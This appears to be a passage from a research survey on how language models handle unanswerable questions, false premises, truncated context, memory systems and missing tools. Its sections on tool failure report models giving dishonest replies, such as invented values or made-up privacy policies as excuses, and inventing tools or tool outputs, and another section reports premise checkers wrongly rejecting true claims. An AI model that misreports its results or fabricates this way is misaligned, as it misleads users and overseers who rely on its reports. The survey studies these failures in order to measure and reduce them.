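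The models' answer is defensible, because someone who says "given that" is asking what follows if the premise is true, and if it is, $42 is correct. People normally accept such premises in conversation, as Stalnaker's account of presupposition would suggest. Once the price is part of the input, the input is enough to answer the question. Madiraju accepts this reading, because no prompt in the main experiment told the models to reject premises that the question introduced.

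Other results are harder to explain as conditional reasoning. Models sometimes wrote that the passage stated the invented premise, which is false under any interpretation. Madiraju also changed one intermediate value in Gemma-4-E2B's chain of thought to a wrong value that the model could check against the problem. The model flagged the error only 34% of the time. When the change came late in the chain, the model recovered the right answer in 34.5% of cases, compared with 97.9% when the value was deleted.

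The effect on SQuAD is less general than the Normans example suggests. When the question asserted a missing fact instead of asking for it, Gemma-4-E2B's flagging rate fell from 94.7% to 52.7%. The two Qwen models flagged 100% and 96.7% of the asserted facts, slightly more than when the question asked for them. Madiraju considers these two results uninformative because the rates were already near the maximum. But the rates could still have fallen, so the results count against a general effect.

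When Madiraju told Gemma-4-E2B to label each question ANSWER, ASK or REJECT before replying, its accuracy on answerable questions fell from 0.608 to 0.392, and the rate at which it correctly rejected contradictory ones fell from 0.300 to 0.050. This result comes from one prompt on one small model, so other wordings may work better.

The deciding control would repeat the main experiment but instruct the models to use only facts from the original problem and to point out any that the question adds. If the models then flagged usable and unusable premises equally often, that would show they had earlier been accepting the added premises only for the sake of the question. If they still adopted the usable ones, they would be failing to make a check that the prompt requested. The distinction matters most when a premise comes from a retrieved page or another program, because neither is entitled, as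 a user is, to set the terms of a question.

### "Not in what I have" and "not in the document"

A model can read only the text in its context window, which may be a small part of the document the user has in mind. Software may cut off a long file, a search may return three pages out of forty, and a chat application may drop or summarize earlier messages. So even when the model correctly finds that something is missing from its text, it can be wrong to say that the document lacks it.

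Suppose that 80% of leases of a certain kind contain a break clause, which lets the tenant leave early, and that the clause is equally likely to be on any page. A model receives the first 60 pages of a 100-page lease and would find the clause if it were there. If it finds none, Bayes' rule gives

P(clause | none found) = (0.80 × 0.40) / (0.80 × 0.40 + 0.20 × 1) ≈ 0.62

The lease probably does have a break clause, even though none appears in the first 60 of its 100 pages. If 70% of such clauses come in the last 40 pages, the probability rises to about 0.74. The model would need all 100 pages to justify saying "the lease has no break clause", because the closed-world assumption holds for the whole lease but not for the part that fits in the window. A useful reply to the tenant is "There is no break clause in the first 60 pages, but I don't have the rest."

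To recognize that pages are missing, a model needs some sign of it, such as a table of contents, a sentence that breaks off, or a notice from the software. Ordinary truncation may not leave one. The tests in *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for German public administration, shorten documents that are too long by cutting text from the end, and leave the instructions intact.

Truncation can also distort tests of how well models handle long texts. *Distractor-Aware Truncation* (2026) compared two ways of shortening the input. Removing the middle deleted the fact needed to answer in the vast majority of cases, and every model's score fell sharply as the text got shorter. When only irrelevant text was removed, scores stayed level or improved. The scores fell under the first method because the answer was no longer in the text, not because the models had become worse at reading. In those cases, a model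 would have been right to report that the answer was missing.

### Noticing that text is missing

In *AbsenceBench*, Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) tested whether models notice gaps under unusually easy conditions. They removed about 10% of the lines from poems, number sequences and code changes, then gave models both the original and the shortened version and asked which lines were missing. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning, had an F1 score of 71.2%, and GPT-4o had 42.0%. When the researchers inserted extra lines instead, three models found them with scores of about 99.5% in poems and at least 86.2% in code.

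Fu and colleagues suggest that the cause is attention, the mechanism by which a model looks up earlier text. Attention compares the current position with a "key" for each piece of text in the window, and a deleted line has no key. Their explanation is supported by the fact that scores rose by 35.7% on average when a placeholder marked each gap. But the original version contained the missing lines and their keys, so the models had the information they needed and failed to compare the two texts. A user whose file has been cut off usually supplies no original, which makes the gap harder to detect. The result still suggests an easy precaution for software that shortens a text, which is to mark each cut.

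These models date from 2025 or earlier, but newer work has found similar problems. In one example from *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), a model that judged clinical notes as a whole passed every version of a note, while a procedure that checked one fact at a time identified a missing fact. When asked whether the answer to a worked solution followed, the largest model in Madiraju's tests flagged 29.3% of solutions with an invented fact but only 4.7% of those with a deleted step. Some deleted steps were easy to infer, so passing those solutions was not always a mistake.

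Models also behave as though missing text were present, much as they describe images they never received. *Beyond Facts* (2025) describes a task in which models received an article and a response and had to judge how well the response answered a query, but the query was missing. They often judged how well the response summarized the article instead. In another task, where the articles were missing, some models invented them.

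### Searching again before giving up

When the missing text exists elsewhere, the best response may be to search again. *Challenges in Information-Seeking QA* (2020) examined 800 questions labeled unanswerable in two datasets. It separated questions that were invalid or had false premises from factual questions whose answers were on the web but not in the supplied article. A better search would help only with the factual questions.

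*Unlocking dependable responses with Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform’s Agentic RAG* (Rashtchian and Juan, 2026) describes a Google product that checks for sufficient context before it answers. In its example, a doctor asks about a patient's discharge medications, diet and allergic reactions. The first search finds the medications and the diet but no mention of allergies. The checking component detects that this information is missing and requests a search for "rashes" or "adverse events", and the second search finds it. A system that treated the first results as complete might have told the doctor that there were no reactions.

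The product answered 90.1% of questions correctly in a test where it had to choose among four document collections. All of the questions had reference answers, so the score does not measure whether the product stops at the right time when the records lack the information.

Stopping rules can also bring back the problem with partial evidence. *MARA* (Wu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that reads ranked documents a few at a time and labels the evidence sufficient, partly sufficient or insufficient. It saves useful material from partly sufficient documents and keeps reading. If it runs out of documents, it abstains only when it has saved nothing. Otherwise, it answers from evidence that it never judged sufficient.

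In documents with tables, charts and page layouts, evidence may also lie outside the running text. Napolitano, Cagliero and Battiloro (2026), in *Benchmarking Visual LLMs Resilience to Unanswerable Questions on Visually Rich Documents*, made questions unanswerable by replacing a name or other detail with one of the same type from elsewhere in the document. They tested 12 models with single pages and with whole documents, because the answer to a question may be missing from one page but present on another. *InSight-doc* (2026) describes a model that looks over a long document and then examines selected regions more closely over several turns. In one setting, this approach raised F1 scores on the unanswerable questions in two existing tests by 15.0 and 19.2 points.

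### Conversations that a system drops or condenses

Conversations and records that span months or years raise the same problem. In *Can LLMs Reason Over Long Horizons?* (2026), Akinrele, Amiri Golilarz and colleagues tested four small open models on simulated patient histories averaging about 35,000 tokens. The models received either the full history, only the most recent part, excerpts found by search, short facts that another model had extracted, or a mix of excerpts and facts. Of the 1,000 questions, 286 had premises that the history did not support.

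On average, the models handled 14.8% of those 286 questions correctly with the full history and 33.5% with the extracted facts. Mistral-7B distorts this comparison because it produced a valid reply to only 179 of the 1,000 questions when given the full history, and the failures counted as wrong. Without Mistral, the averages are 14.0% and 23.9%, and the mix of excerpts and facts does best at 25.4%. The mix also gave the highest accuracy on answerable questions, so better-chosen text helped with both kinds of question. Two judging models agreed on only 78.7% of replies, so small differences mean little.

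Condensing a history loses details: the extraction step kept at most ten facts per hospital stay, from conversations that averaged about 56 turns. Giving a model only the most recent part of the history leaves out whole stays. With this shortened input, Qwen3-8B answered 83.8% of questions correctly when the evidence was from the last few stays, but 36.1% when it was more than 20 stays back. For many questions about older stays, it would have been accurate to reply that the answer was not in the part of the history provided, but the test counted any reply without the answer as wrong.

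Tests of long-term memory often use "abstention" in a narrower sense. LongMemEval, a widely used test, has 500 questions about long chat histories. According to *DeferMem* (2026), its 30 abstention questions are ordinary ones altered to contain false premises. The evaluation in *GRAVITY* (2026) leaves out 446 adversarial questions from LoCoMo, another common test.

Long, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested missing facts and false premises separately in *MemTrace*. Some questions were about things the user had never mentioned, and others contained a premise that contradicted what the user had said. The table shows six of the 13 systems.

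| System | How it keeps the conversation | Never mentioned: correct reply | False premise: corrected | False premise: abstained instead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mem0 | Separate memory store | 99.3% | 14.6% | 82.5% |
| AMem | Separate memory store | 97.4% | 20.1% | 78.3% |
| REMem | Separate memory store | 94.5% | 35.1% | 61.8% |
| BM25 | Keyword search | 96.6% | 76.7% | 20.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Full history in the window | 96.0% | 79.8% | 15.2% |
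| Qwen3.5-35B | Full history in the window | 89.6% | 88.6% | 8.4% |

Mem0 almost never invented a fact, but when a question assumed something the user had earlier contradicted, it usually responded as though the user had never mentioned the subject. If a user who has mentioned a penicillin allergy later asks, "Since I have no allergies, which antibiotic is best?", a reply that there is no information about allergies does not correct the dangerous mistake.

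Long and colleagues conclude that the main problem is using evidence rather than finding it. In a sample of 300 ordinary memory questions, a simple search found the right conversation but the system still failed in 220 cases, while the search missed it in only 21. However, that search ran on the original conversations, not on what each system had stored. If Mem0 dropped the allergy when it condensed the conversation, the model that wrote the reply had nothing to correct the user with, and its statement "I have no information about that" accurately described its input. Checking what Mem0 had stored for each failed question would show whether the fact was lost in storage, missed by the system's own search, or left unused by the model that wrote the answer.

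## Questions asked without any document

Many questions come without a document, so a language model has only the prompt and whatever it retained from training. Nobody can search that training as they would a document, which makes it harder to tell a question with no settled answer from one whose answer the model never learned. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked DeepSeek-V3, a large open model, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to reply only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different dates, all wrong. The birthday is on record somewhere, so "I don't know, but you could look it up" would have been a better reply than a guess.

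### Six reasons to abstain

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) combines 20 datasets containing more than 35,000 unanswerable questions and tests 20 models on them. The questions fall into six scenarios, which can overlap.

| Scenario | Why the model should not answer directly | Useful reply |
|---|---|---|
| False premise | The question assumes something untrue | Correct the assumption |
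| Answer unknown | No agreed answer exists, and more detail would not help | Explain that nobody knows |
| Stale | The answer may have changed since training | Give the old answer with its date, or check a current source |
| Underspecified context | The situation described lacks a necessary detail | Ask for the detail |
| Underspecified intent | The wording leaves the user's meaning unclear | Ask what the user means |
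| Subjective | The answer depends on personal views or experience | Describe the main views |

If someone asks how much prednisone to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram but doesn't mention the dog's weight, the model can ask for the weight and then answer. Asking for more detail wouldn't help if nobody knew the answer.

A judging model classifies each reply only as abstaining or not, and a caveat, a correction and a plain "I don't know" all count as abstaining. The scores therefore don't measure whether a model can tell these scenarios apart. The judge was right on 88% of a human-labeled sample. Some of the datasets, such as SQuAD 2.0, also supply a passage, so the overall averages aren't limited to questions asked without a document.

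Abstention recall ranged from nearly zero on a medical dataset to nearly perfect on a set of questions that nobody can answer. Increasing the size of Llama models from 8 billion to 405 billion parameters barely changed the average. The 20 models tested, which include GPT-4o, o1 and Gemini 1.5 Pro, are well behind those available in December 2026.

Stale questions are unusual because the model's answer was once correct and nothing in the prompt shows that it is out of date. On the dataset for this scenario, the models that answered more questions correctly abstained less, possibly because a model that has memorized more facts has also memorized more outdated ones.

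### Abstention after training to reason

Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models with the ordinary models they were built from. DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B was built from Llama 3.3 70B, and s1.1 from Qwen 2.5 32B. Abstention fell by 24% on average after reasoning training, even on mathematics and science questions, where s1.1's accuracy had improved. The models often made up the missing information. Their reasoning contained more expressions of doubt than their final answers did.

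Letting s1.1 reason for longer raised its accuracy, but its abstention recall stayed the same or fell. The results for OpenAI's o1 were mixed, as were the effects of reasoning in the tests with physics videos.

Two pairs of models are a small sample, but later work supports the same conclusion. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues, 2026) compared reasoning and ordinary versions from six model families. The ordinary versions were better at abstaining than at answering, while the reverse was true of the reasoning versions.

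Tülu 3 is a series of open models with a version published after each stage of training, which can help show how each stage affects abstention. Training on example replies and then on human preferences improved abstention in most scenarios. However, training on example replies sharply reduced it when context was missing, perhaps because the examples included few such questions. A final stage, which rewarded answers that a program could verify, reduced abstention again. Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that rewarding clear-cut correct answers leads models to give definite answers even when they should not.

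### Right, wrong and unanswerable

A model can fail by giving a wrong answer to an answerable question or by answering a question it should have rejected. Wagner measured both failures on one question set, SelfAware. Wagner gave five small models 240 or 300 questions each, half of them unanswerable, and the models got 28% to 42% of the answerable ones right. The questions fell into three groups: answered correctly, answered wrongly and unanswerable.

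For each question, Wagner recorded the model's confidence, based on the probabilities it gave to the words of its answer, and an answerability probe's score. The table shows the averages for Gemma 2 2B, on a scale where zero is roughly the average over all questions.

| Score | Answered correctly | Answered wrongly | Unanswerable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 0.77 | −0.23 | −0.05 |
| Answerability probe | 0.90 | 0.86 | −0.90 |

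Confidence separated right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.64 to 0.84 across the five models. But Gemma's confidence was about the same on unanswerable questions as on those it got wrong, so a confidence threshold cannot reject one group without rejecting much of the other. The probe separated unanswerable questions from the rest almost perfectly but gave right and wrong answers nearly the same score.

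The probe's training had put correctly and wrongly answered questions in the same class, which might have forced their scores together. Wagner retrained it without the wrongly answered questions, and it still grouped them with the correctly answered ones. Wording could also explain this result, because both groups consist of answerable questions from the same sources, and a classifier based only on vocabulary would group them together too. This is a serious possibility on SelfAware, where word counts alone predicted answerability fairly well.

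Asking the models directly whether they could answer each question correctly worked well for Gemma (AUROC 0.88) and Llama-3.1-8B (0.81), but poorly for the Qwen models (0.61 to 0.66). Asking can therefore sometimes reveal that a model can't answer a question correctly when its ordinary confidence doesn't.

### False premises in real questions

CREPE, a dataset of questions from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five", is a harder test. About a quarter of its questions contain a false presupposition. Questions with and without one come from the same forum and period, so wording is a much weaker clue to which is which. Classifiers based on confidence reached an AUROC of at most 0.58, so the models answered faulty questions about as confidently as sound ones. Two methods based on the models' hidden states reached 0.69 to 0.78. Asking the model directly whether the premises were true gave 0.64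 to 0.67 for four models and 0.43 for the fifth, which is below the 0.5 expected from guessing.

Wagner then tested whether the hidden signal could improve replies. One prompt just asked for an answer, and another told the model to point out any false assumption instead of answering. A third approach used the second prompt only for the 35% of questions that the probe rated most suspicious. The test had 120 questions with false premises and 120 sound ones, none of which the probe had seen in training.

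| Approach | Llama-3.1-8B: false premises challenged | Llama-3.1-8B: sound questions challenged | Qwen2.5-7B: false premises challenged | Qwen2.5-7B: sound questions challenged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never ask for a challenge | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Always ask | 74% | 57% | 76% | 78% |
| Ask for a random 35% | 26% | 20% | 27% | 27% |
| Ask when the probe is suspicious | 42% | 14% | 41% | 16% |

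When the prompt always asked Llama to challenge the question, Llama objected to more than half of the sound questions. For example, it claimed that Neosporin, an antibiotic ointment, is not an antibiotic. The prompt made the model object more often but did not make it much better at recognizing what was false.

In this balanced sample, the probe raised the share of Llama's challenges that concerned a real false premise from about 56% to 75%. That gain is smaller than the rough tripling of precision that Wagner describes. If a quarter of questions had false premises, as in CREPE, the share would rise from about 30% to only about 50%.

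Noticing a false premise is also easier than correcting it. When Llama received the challenge prompt with every question, an automatic check marked only 53% of its explicit challenges to false premises as correct. The check can miss correct replies that are worded differently, but Llama did make up some of its corrections.

### Separate limits for two kinds of error

Since confidence and answerability detect different failures, Wagner proposes a system that answers only when both scores are high enough. It is set to answer at most 15% of unanswerable questions and to release at most 50% of its wrong answers. The goal is to release as many correct answers as possible within these limits.

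The procedure chooses the two thresholds on one set of questions and counts errors on another. It then calculates an upper bound on each true error rate, to allow for luck in a small sample. For example, Qwen2.5-3B answered only one of 28 unanswerable questions, or 3.6%, but the upper bound was 16%, just over the limit.

Llama-3.1-8B had only 16 correct answers. It met both limits and released 12 of them (75%), compared with five (31%) using a threshold on confidence alone. Combining the two scores into one released 13, but a single score cannot show which kind of error caused a rejection. When Wagner repeated the whole procedure with 100 random splits of the data, Llama met both limits in 68 of them.

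A 50% limit on wrong answers is very lenient, and none of the models could meet a stricter one with so little data. Because the signal was weaker on CREPE, four of the five models could keep their answer rate on false-premise questions within 15% only by answering as few as about 9% to 25% of the sound ones.

### Rejecting premises that a model cannot verify

A common way to handle false premises is to extract each assumption in a question and check it before answering. *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About* (Wang, Shwartz and Gonen, 2026) tested several such methods on four datasets, including CREPE. Methods that handled false premises better almost always did worse on questions without them.

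To find the cause, one experiment skipped the extraction step and gave models the correct list of assumptions to judge as true or false. The table shows results for Gemini 3 Flash, the largest model tested, on questions about cancer and on artificial questions made from database facts.

| What Gemini 3 Flash could use | Cancer: false assumptions rejected | Cancer: true assumptions accepted | Database facts: false assumptions rejected | Database facts: true assumptions accepted |
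|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory only | 93% | 33% | 92% | 74% |
| Memory and longer reasoning | 98% | 22% | 92% | 72% |
| All the supplied passages | 98% | 25% | 95% | 66% |
| Web search | 96% | 31% | 94% | 76% |

The model rejected two thirds of the true assumptions about cancer when it relied on memory, and neither reasoning nor web search helped. Wang and colleagues conclude that the checkers reject assumptions they cannot verify. This is again the closed-world rule, which treats an unsupported premise as false. The rule is especially unsuitable for what people say about themselves. If a patient mentions that her doctor has prescribed tamoxifen, a model has no good reason to deny it, even though no website can confirm it.

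How much these mistakes matter depends on how often real questions contain false premises. Wang and colleagues found them in about 13% of 100 questions from a collection of real chats. They scored replies from 1 to 5 and weighted the average score on false-premise questions, V_F, and on sound ones, V_T, accordingly:

overall score = 0.13 V_F + 0.87 V_T

If 13% of questions contain a false premise, a method's gain of two points on those questions is canceled by a loss of 0.3 points on sound ones. By this measure, answering directly without any check was the best method. But the measure gives every point the same value, and a false belief about cancer treatment may do far more harm than an unnecessary correction. The 13% is also a rough estimate from a small sample, and the share may be higher for medical questions.

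### Impossible questions and unclear ones

Some questions break a rule, so no evidence could answer them. For instance, the cotangent of −540° is undefined, yet models sometimes answer 0. In *Recognition–Refusal Misalignment in LLMs*, Du and Hu (2026) distinguish such questions from those that lack evidence or rest on false premises. They paired impossible mathematics and programming questions with similar answerable ones and tested 11 models with 1.7 billion to 70 billion parameters.

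A single direction in the hidden states separated valid questions from faulty ones before the models replied, with an average AUROC of 0.939. The matched pairs reduce the influence of topic and style, but a probe could still learn to recognize a symbol such as a zero after a division sign. When the experimenters added the direction to Mistral-7B's hidden states, the share of valid programming questions that the model treated as faulty rose from 2.1% at the weakest setting to 35.4% at the strongest. Random directions had almost no effect. Language models did much of the labeling, so the exact figures are uncertain.

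Du and Hu suggest that the models answer anyway because this signal is not connected to the mechanism they use to refuse harmful requests. After removing what answerable questions have in common, they found that the signal's direction and the refusal direction were almost at right angles, with an average cosine of 0.087. Without that step, the average was 0.24 and reached 0.78 in one case. Du and Hu attribute most of the difference to shared topics and formats. Itai and colleagues found that steering with one abstention direction could affect other kinds of refusal, so the angle alone does not prove that the mechanisms are separate.

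A model may detect that something is wrong without identifying what. Lee (2026), in *When Language Describes the Impossible*, asked Gemma 3 4B to label 85 statements as coherent, contradictory, paradoxical or underdetermined. An underdetermined statement doesn't contradict itself but raises a real question, such as whether a ship is still the same after someone replaces every plank.

Gemma labeled 55.3% of the 85 statements correctly. It labeled 58 of them as paradoxes, including half of the 24 contradictions and seven of the 12 underdetermined statements. It recognized 92.6% of the problematic statements as not coherent, but only 41.2% of the coherent statements as coherent. A probe distinguished coherent statements from the others with a balanced accuracy of 0.79, where guessing would score 0.5. Classifiers based on length or wording reached at most 0.54.

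Gemma's own labels reached only 0.67 on the same distinction. But the study is small, and its underdetermined statements come from only three basic examples.

### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

Most tests of language models give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention. Kalai and colleagues argue that this encourages models to guess, much as it encourages students to guess in exams. Suppose instead that a test subtracts c points for a wrong answer. A model whose answer has a probability p of being right can then expect

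p − (1 − p)c

If c is zero, the expected score is p, so any chance of being right beats abstaining. A random guess at a birthday is worth 1/365 of a point, and "I don't know" is worth nothing. If the penalty is c = t/(1 − t), the expected score becomes

(p − t) / (1 − t)

This is positive only when p is greater than t. A penalty of one point makes answering worthwhile above 50% confidence, a penalty of three points above 75%, and a penalty of nine points above 90%.

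Kalai and colleagues also explain why models invent facts. A model can't work out a person's birthday from other facts about them, so it must learn the date from its training text. If 20% of the birthdays in the text appear exactly once, the theory predicts that the model will invent at least 20% of birthdays after its first stage of training. Later training could teach the model to abstain instead, but leaderboards based on accuracy rank a model that guesses above an otherwise identical one that admits uncertainty. The version published in *Nature*, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), makes the same case against tests based on accuracy. Kalai and colleagues want developers to change how the main tests are scored, because a few extra tests for hallucination would not outweigh them.

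A penalty works only if the model's confidence falls when it should abstain. On CREPE, confidence was no lower on questions with false premises than on questions with sound ones, so a model could accept a false premise, be 90% confident in its answer, and give that answer despite a three-point penalty. To discourage such answers, a test also has to include faulty questions and award points for correcting them. The penalty is better suited to questions like the one about the birthday, where an answer exists and the model's confidence can reflect its uncertainty.

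### Rewarding honesty about confidence and missing information

Training can change the incentive directly. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had models state a confidence q along with each answer and added a penalty for misjudging it. In its simplest form, with y equal to 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, such a reward is

reward = y − (q − y)²

A wrong answer scores −0.81 if its stated confidence is 0.9 and −0.01 if it is 0.1. The best strategy is to state the true probability p, which gives an expected reward of p². This is never negative, so the reward still doesn't favor withholding an answer. But it does make the stated confidence more accurate, and another part of the system can use that figure to decide whether to show the answer. The model would learn to state zero confidence on unanswerable questions only if its training included such questions.

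Tsvilodub and colleagues noticed that models often identified the missing information within the first quarter of their reasoning but continued reasoning anyway. They then trained four small reasoning models on a mixture of questions, about 60% of which were unanswerable. In a separate experiment, 83 people spent about as long on unanswerable questions as on answerable ones.

Their reward, called SURE, therefore discourages reasoning after the model has found the gap:

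reward = 0.5 + 0.5 × accuracy − 0.5 × (n − k)/n

Accuracy is 1 for a correct answer or a correct abstention and 0 otherwise. The reasoning has n sentences, and k is the first one that identifies missing information. A model that finds the gap in sentence 10 and abstains at sentence 40 receives a reward of 0.625. If it abstains at sentence 12 instead, it receives about 0.92. If it answers at sentence 40, it receives 0.125. A model could in theory raise its reward by mentioning the gap later, but the trained models mentioned it at about the same point as before training, or earlier.

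SURE raised abstention recall by an average of 0.175 according to the study's results section, although the figure in its abstract is 14.7%. Accuracy on answerable questions fell by 0.03. Average reasoning length on unanswerable questions fell from 1,261 tokens to 591. Rewarding accuracy alone also raised abstention and lowered accuracy on answerable questions by 0.02, but it barely shortened the reasoning. Much of the improvement in abstention therefore probably comes from training on unanswerable questions and counting abstention as correct, as in Rep2Act's training on photographs. The prompt also included a warning that information might be missing, so these results do not measure whether the models would abstain without one.

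### Interrupting the reasoning

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*, tried to improve abstention without retraining the models. They gave models mathematics problems with missing or unclear conditions and told them to reply "I don't know" if a problem was unsolvable. DeepSeek's R1-Distill-Llama-8B did so for only 16.9% of the unanswerable problems. It invented an answer to 27.8% and reached the token limit before finishing the other 55.3%, a failure that a score counting only wrong answers would miss.

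The experimenters stopped models partway through their reasoning and asked for an immediate reply or an explanation of what was wrong with the problem. In many cases where the models had failed, they could correctly explain the flaw. Probes also got better at telling answerable problems from unanswerable ones as the reasoning went on, with most reaching more than 80% accuracy by the end.

Liu and colleagues' method checks such a probe after each segment of reasoning. If the probe indicates that the problem is unanswerable, the system warns the model that information may be missing, tells it not to make assumptions, and gives it a chance to stop early. Abstention by R1-Distill-Llama-8B rose from 16.9% to 60.9%, while its accuracy on answerable problems fell only from 62.0% to 60.9%. Qwen3-14B's abstention rose from 54.2% to 78.2%, while its accuracy on answerable problems fell by 1.5 percentage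 points.

The warning mattered more than the early stop. With the early stop alone, R1-Distill-Llama-8B invented answers to 33.4% of the unanswerable problems, more than without any intervention, because ending the reasoning sooner turned some unfinished replies into invented answers.

Most of the new abstentions also came with a good explanation, and the model gave the correct reason for 53.2% of all unanswerable problems, up from 14.4%. On a second set of simpler mathematics problems, its abstention rate rose from 30.7% to 54.7%. Both sets contain problems where a missing condition can prevent the calculation. A false premise in an everyday question does not necessarily prevent an answer, and Wagner's probes were much less accurate on such questions.

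## Tools an agent does not have

A language model cannot learn from training the status of an order a customer placed last week. Developers therefore turn models into *agents* by giving them tools, which are programs the model can call, such as an order search. The agent receives a list of each tool's name, purpose and inputs, and the tools on this list limit what it can find out about the case at hand.

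### Four results that look alike

Suppose a shop's assistant has one tool, a search that covers orders from the last 90 days.

| Situation | What happens | Justified reply |
|---|---|---|
| The record does not exist | A customer asks about order 5512, supposedly placed last week. The search works and finds nothing. | "I can't find an order 5512 from the last 90 days. Could you check the number?" |
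| The tool fails | The customer asks the same question, but the search times out or returns an unreadable value. | "The order search isn't working, so I can't tell whether the order exists. I can try again." |
| The tool cannot search the relevant source | The customer placed the order seven months ago. The search works and finds nothing. | "I can only search the last 90 days. Customer service can check older orders." |
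| The tool does not exist | The customer asks where the delivery van is now. | "I have no way to track deliveries. The courier's website may show it." |

The search returns the same output for a nonexistent order as for an old one. Suppose that 95% of customers who give an order number have a real order, that 40% of those orders are more than 90 days old, and that the search never misses a recent one. If the agent doesn't know when the customer ordered, Bayes' rule gives

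P(order exists | nothing found) = (0.95 × 0.40) / (0.95 × 0.40 + 0.05 × 1) ≈ 0.88

An agent that replied "That order does not exist" would therefore be wrong about seven times out of eight. It can ask for the date of purchase, but it has no reason to unless the tool's description or the empty result includes the 90-day limit.

### Failures that a tool does not report

Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026), in *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, tested what an agent tells the user when a tool returns nothing usable. Gemini 2.5 Flash had to look up exact values, such as an account balance, in fictional company systems, and every result was unusable. The main analysis covers 688 requests that the tool should have been able to answer. A reply counted as dishonest if it gave a value without warning that the result was unreliable, or if it gave a false reason for declining, such as an invented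 privacy policy.

| What the tool returned | Dishonest replies |
|---|---|
| "OK", with the value redacted | 45.3% |
| "OK", with a garbled value | 23.3% |
| "OK", with outdated information or an unavailable value | 18.6% |
| "OK", without the necessary field | 14.0% |
| "OK", with no data | 8.1% |
| "OK", cut off before the value | 3.5% |
| A server error or a timeout | 0.0% |

The model reported failures honestly when the tool signaled an error, but often didn't when it had to notice the problem itself. The 45.3% probably overstates the harm, because a reply that gives "redacted" as the balance counts the same as one that makes up a balance.

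Overall, 14.1% of the replies were dishonest. This fell to 0.9% when the prompt required the model to write whether retrieval was "OK" or "FAILED" before answering. Telling the model to check the result, without giving it a way to declare failure, only reduced the rate to 6.5%. The study does not report how often the "OK" or "FAILED" prompt makes the model reject a good result.

Another 336 requests were for something outside the tool's stated purpose, so the model could truthfully decline by citing that limit. A grader that doesn't know what the tool covers can mistake such a reply for an excuse. In a sample, the grading model had marked ten of these replies as dishonest, and a human annotator who could see the tool's description agreed with none of those judgments.

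### Calling a tool that is not there

A model may also invent the tool itself. *AgentRobustBench* (2026) cites bug reports from real software projects in which models called tools that were not on their list or wrote a tool's response themselves.

In *The Reasoning Trap*, Yin, Sha and colleagues (2025) used 296 tools to build two tests of how models respond when they lack the right tool. In the first test, the model had no tools and the user asked for one by name, so the request had a false premise. In the second, the model had only an irrelevant tool, such as a calculator for a question about the weather. Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, invented or misused a tool in 34.8% of cases in the first test and 54.7% in the second.

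After training that rewarded the model for reasoning and then using tools, these rates rose to 90.2% and 100%. The same training without the reasoning step raised them only to 41.4% and 63.6%. Yin and colleagues conclude that reasoning is the main cause. But the version that reasoned also learned the training task much better, so some of the increase may come from a stronger habit of calling tools. Training only on mathematics problems, without tools, also raised the rates.

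The newer Qwen3-8B did much better with no tools, failing in 4.1% of cases with reasoning off and 5.4% with it on. The difference, about 12 requests versus 16, could be due to chance. With an irrelevant tool, its failure rate rose from 36.2% to 56.8% when reasoning was turned on.

Telling the trained Qwen2.5-7B not to use unlisted tools barely helped. Training it to prefer honest replies lowered its rate in the first test from 90.2% to 55.8%, but its score on ordinary tool tasks fell from 0.45 to 0.34.

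Larger models often notice a missing tool. In *AgentAbstain*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested 17 models on 263 matched pairs of tasks. Each pair had one version the model should carry out and one it should decline. When the reason to decline was a missing tool, the models got both versions right 67% of the time on average, and Gemini 3.1 Pro did so 96.7% of the time. When a necessary tool was present but kept failing, the average was about 56%. Of the eight reasons to decline, a missing tool was the easiest for the models and conflicting evidence was the hardest, at 28%.

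### How FeasiGen makes a task infeasible

To test for missing tools on a large scale, researchers need to know which tools a task requires. Cheng, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?*, describe an automatic method called FeasiGen. It starts with tasks from four existing tests, each with a fixed list of tools. GPT-5.5, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 attempt each task, and FeasiGen records which tools each successful run used. If S₁, S₂ and S₃ are the sets of tools from three successful runs, the critical tools are those in all three:

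C = S₁ ∩ S₂ ∩ S₃

FeasiGen then removes C from the list. Suppose a customer wants a refund. The first run uses the account lookup, the order search and the refund tool. The second uses only the order search and the refund tool, and the third uses those two and a page about shipping rules. FeasiGen would remove the order search and the refund tool, which all three runs used, and leave the account lookup and the shipping page.

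From 2,327 original tasks, this produced 1,036 that were meant to be infeasible. Two annotators checked a sample of 283 by asking whether any remaining tool could do the job of the missing ones. After discussing their disagreements, they confirmed that 268 (94.7%) were infeasible.

Cheng and colleagues then tested nine models. They instructed each model to first assess whether the task was feasible and to reply "STOP" if a required tool was missing. They also told it not to work around the missing tool with unrelated ones or answer from its own knowledge. Because of these instructions, the results do not measure whether models abstain without being told to. The main measure is the *false continue rate*, the share of infeasible tasks on which a model carried on. The table also gives the success rate on the original tasks and the average number of tokens used on infeasible tasks. The percentages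 are averages over the four tests.

| Model | Carried on with infeasible tasks | Completed original tasks | Tokens used when it stopped | Tokens used when it carried on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 23.5% | 51.1% | 1,300 | 6,000 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.3% | 50.1% | 1,700 | 3,900 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 44.7% | 59.0% | 2,700 | 7,200 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 48.9% | 59.2% | 3,600 | 9,800 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 54.6% | 59.6% | 3,000 | 8,800 |
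| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 55.4% | 56.5% | 3,800 | 10,300 |
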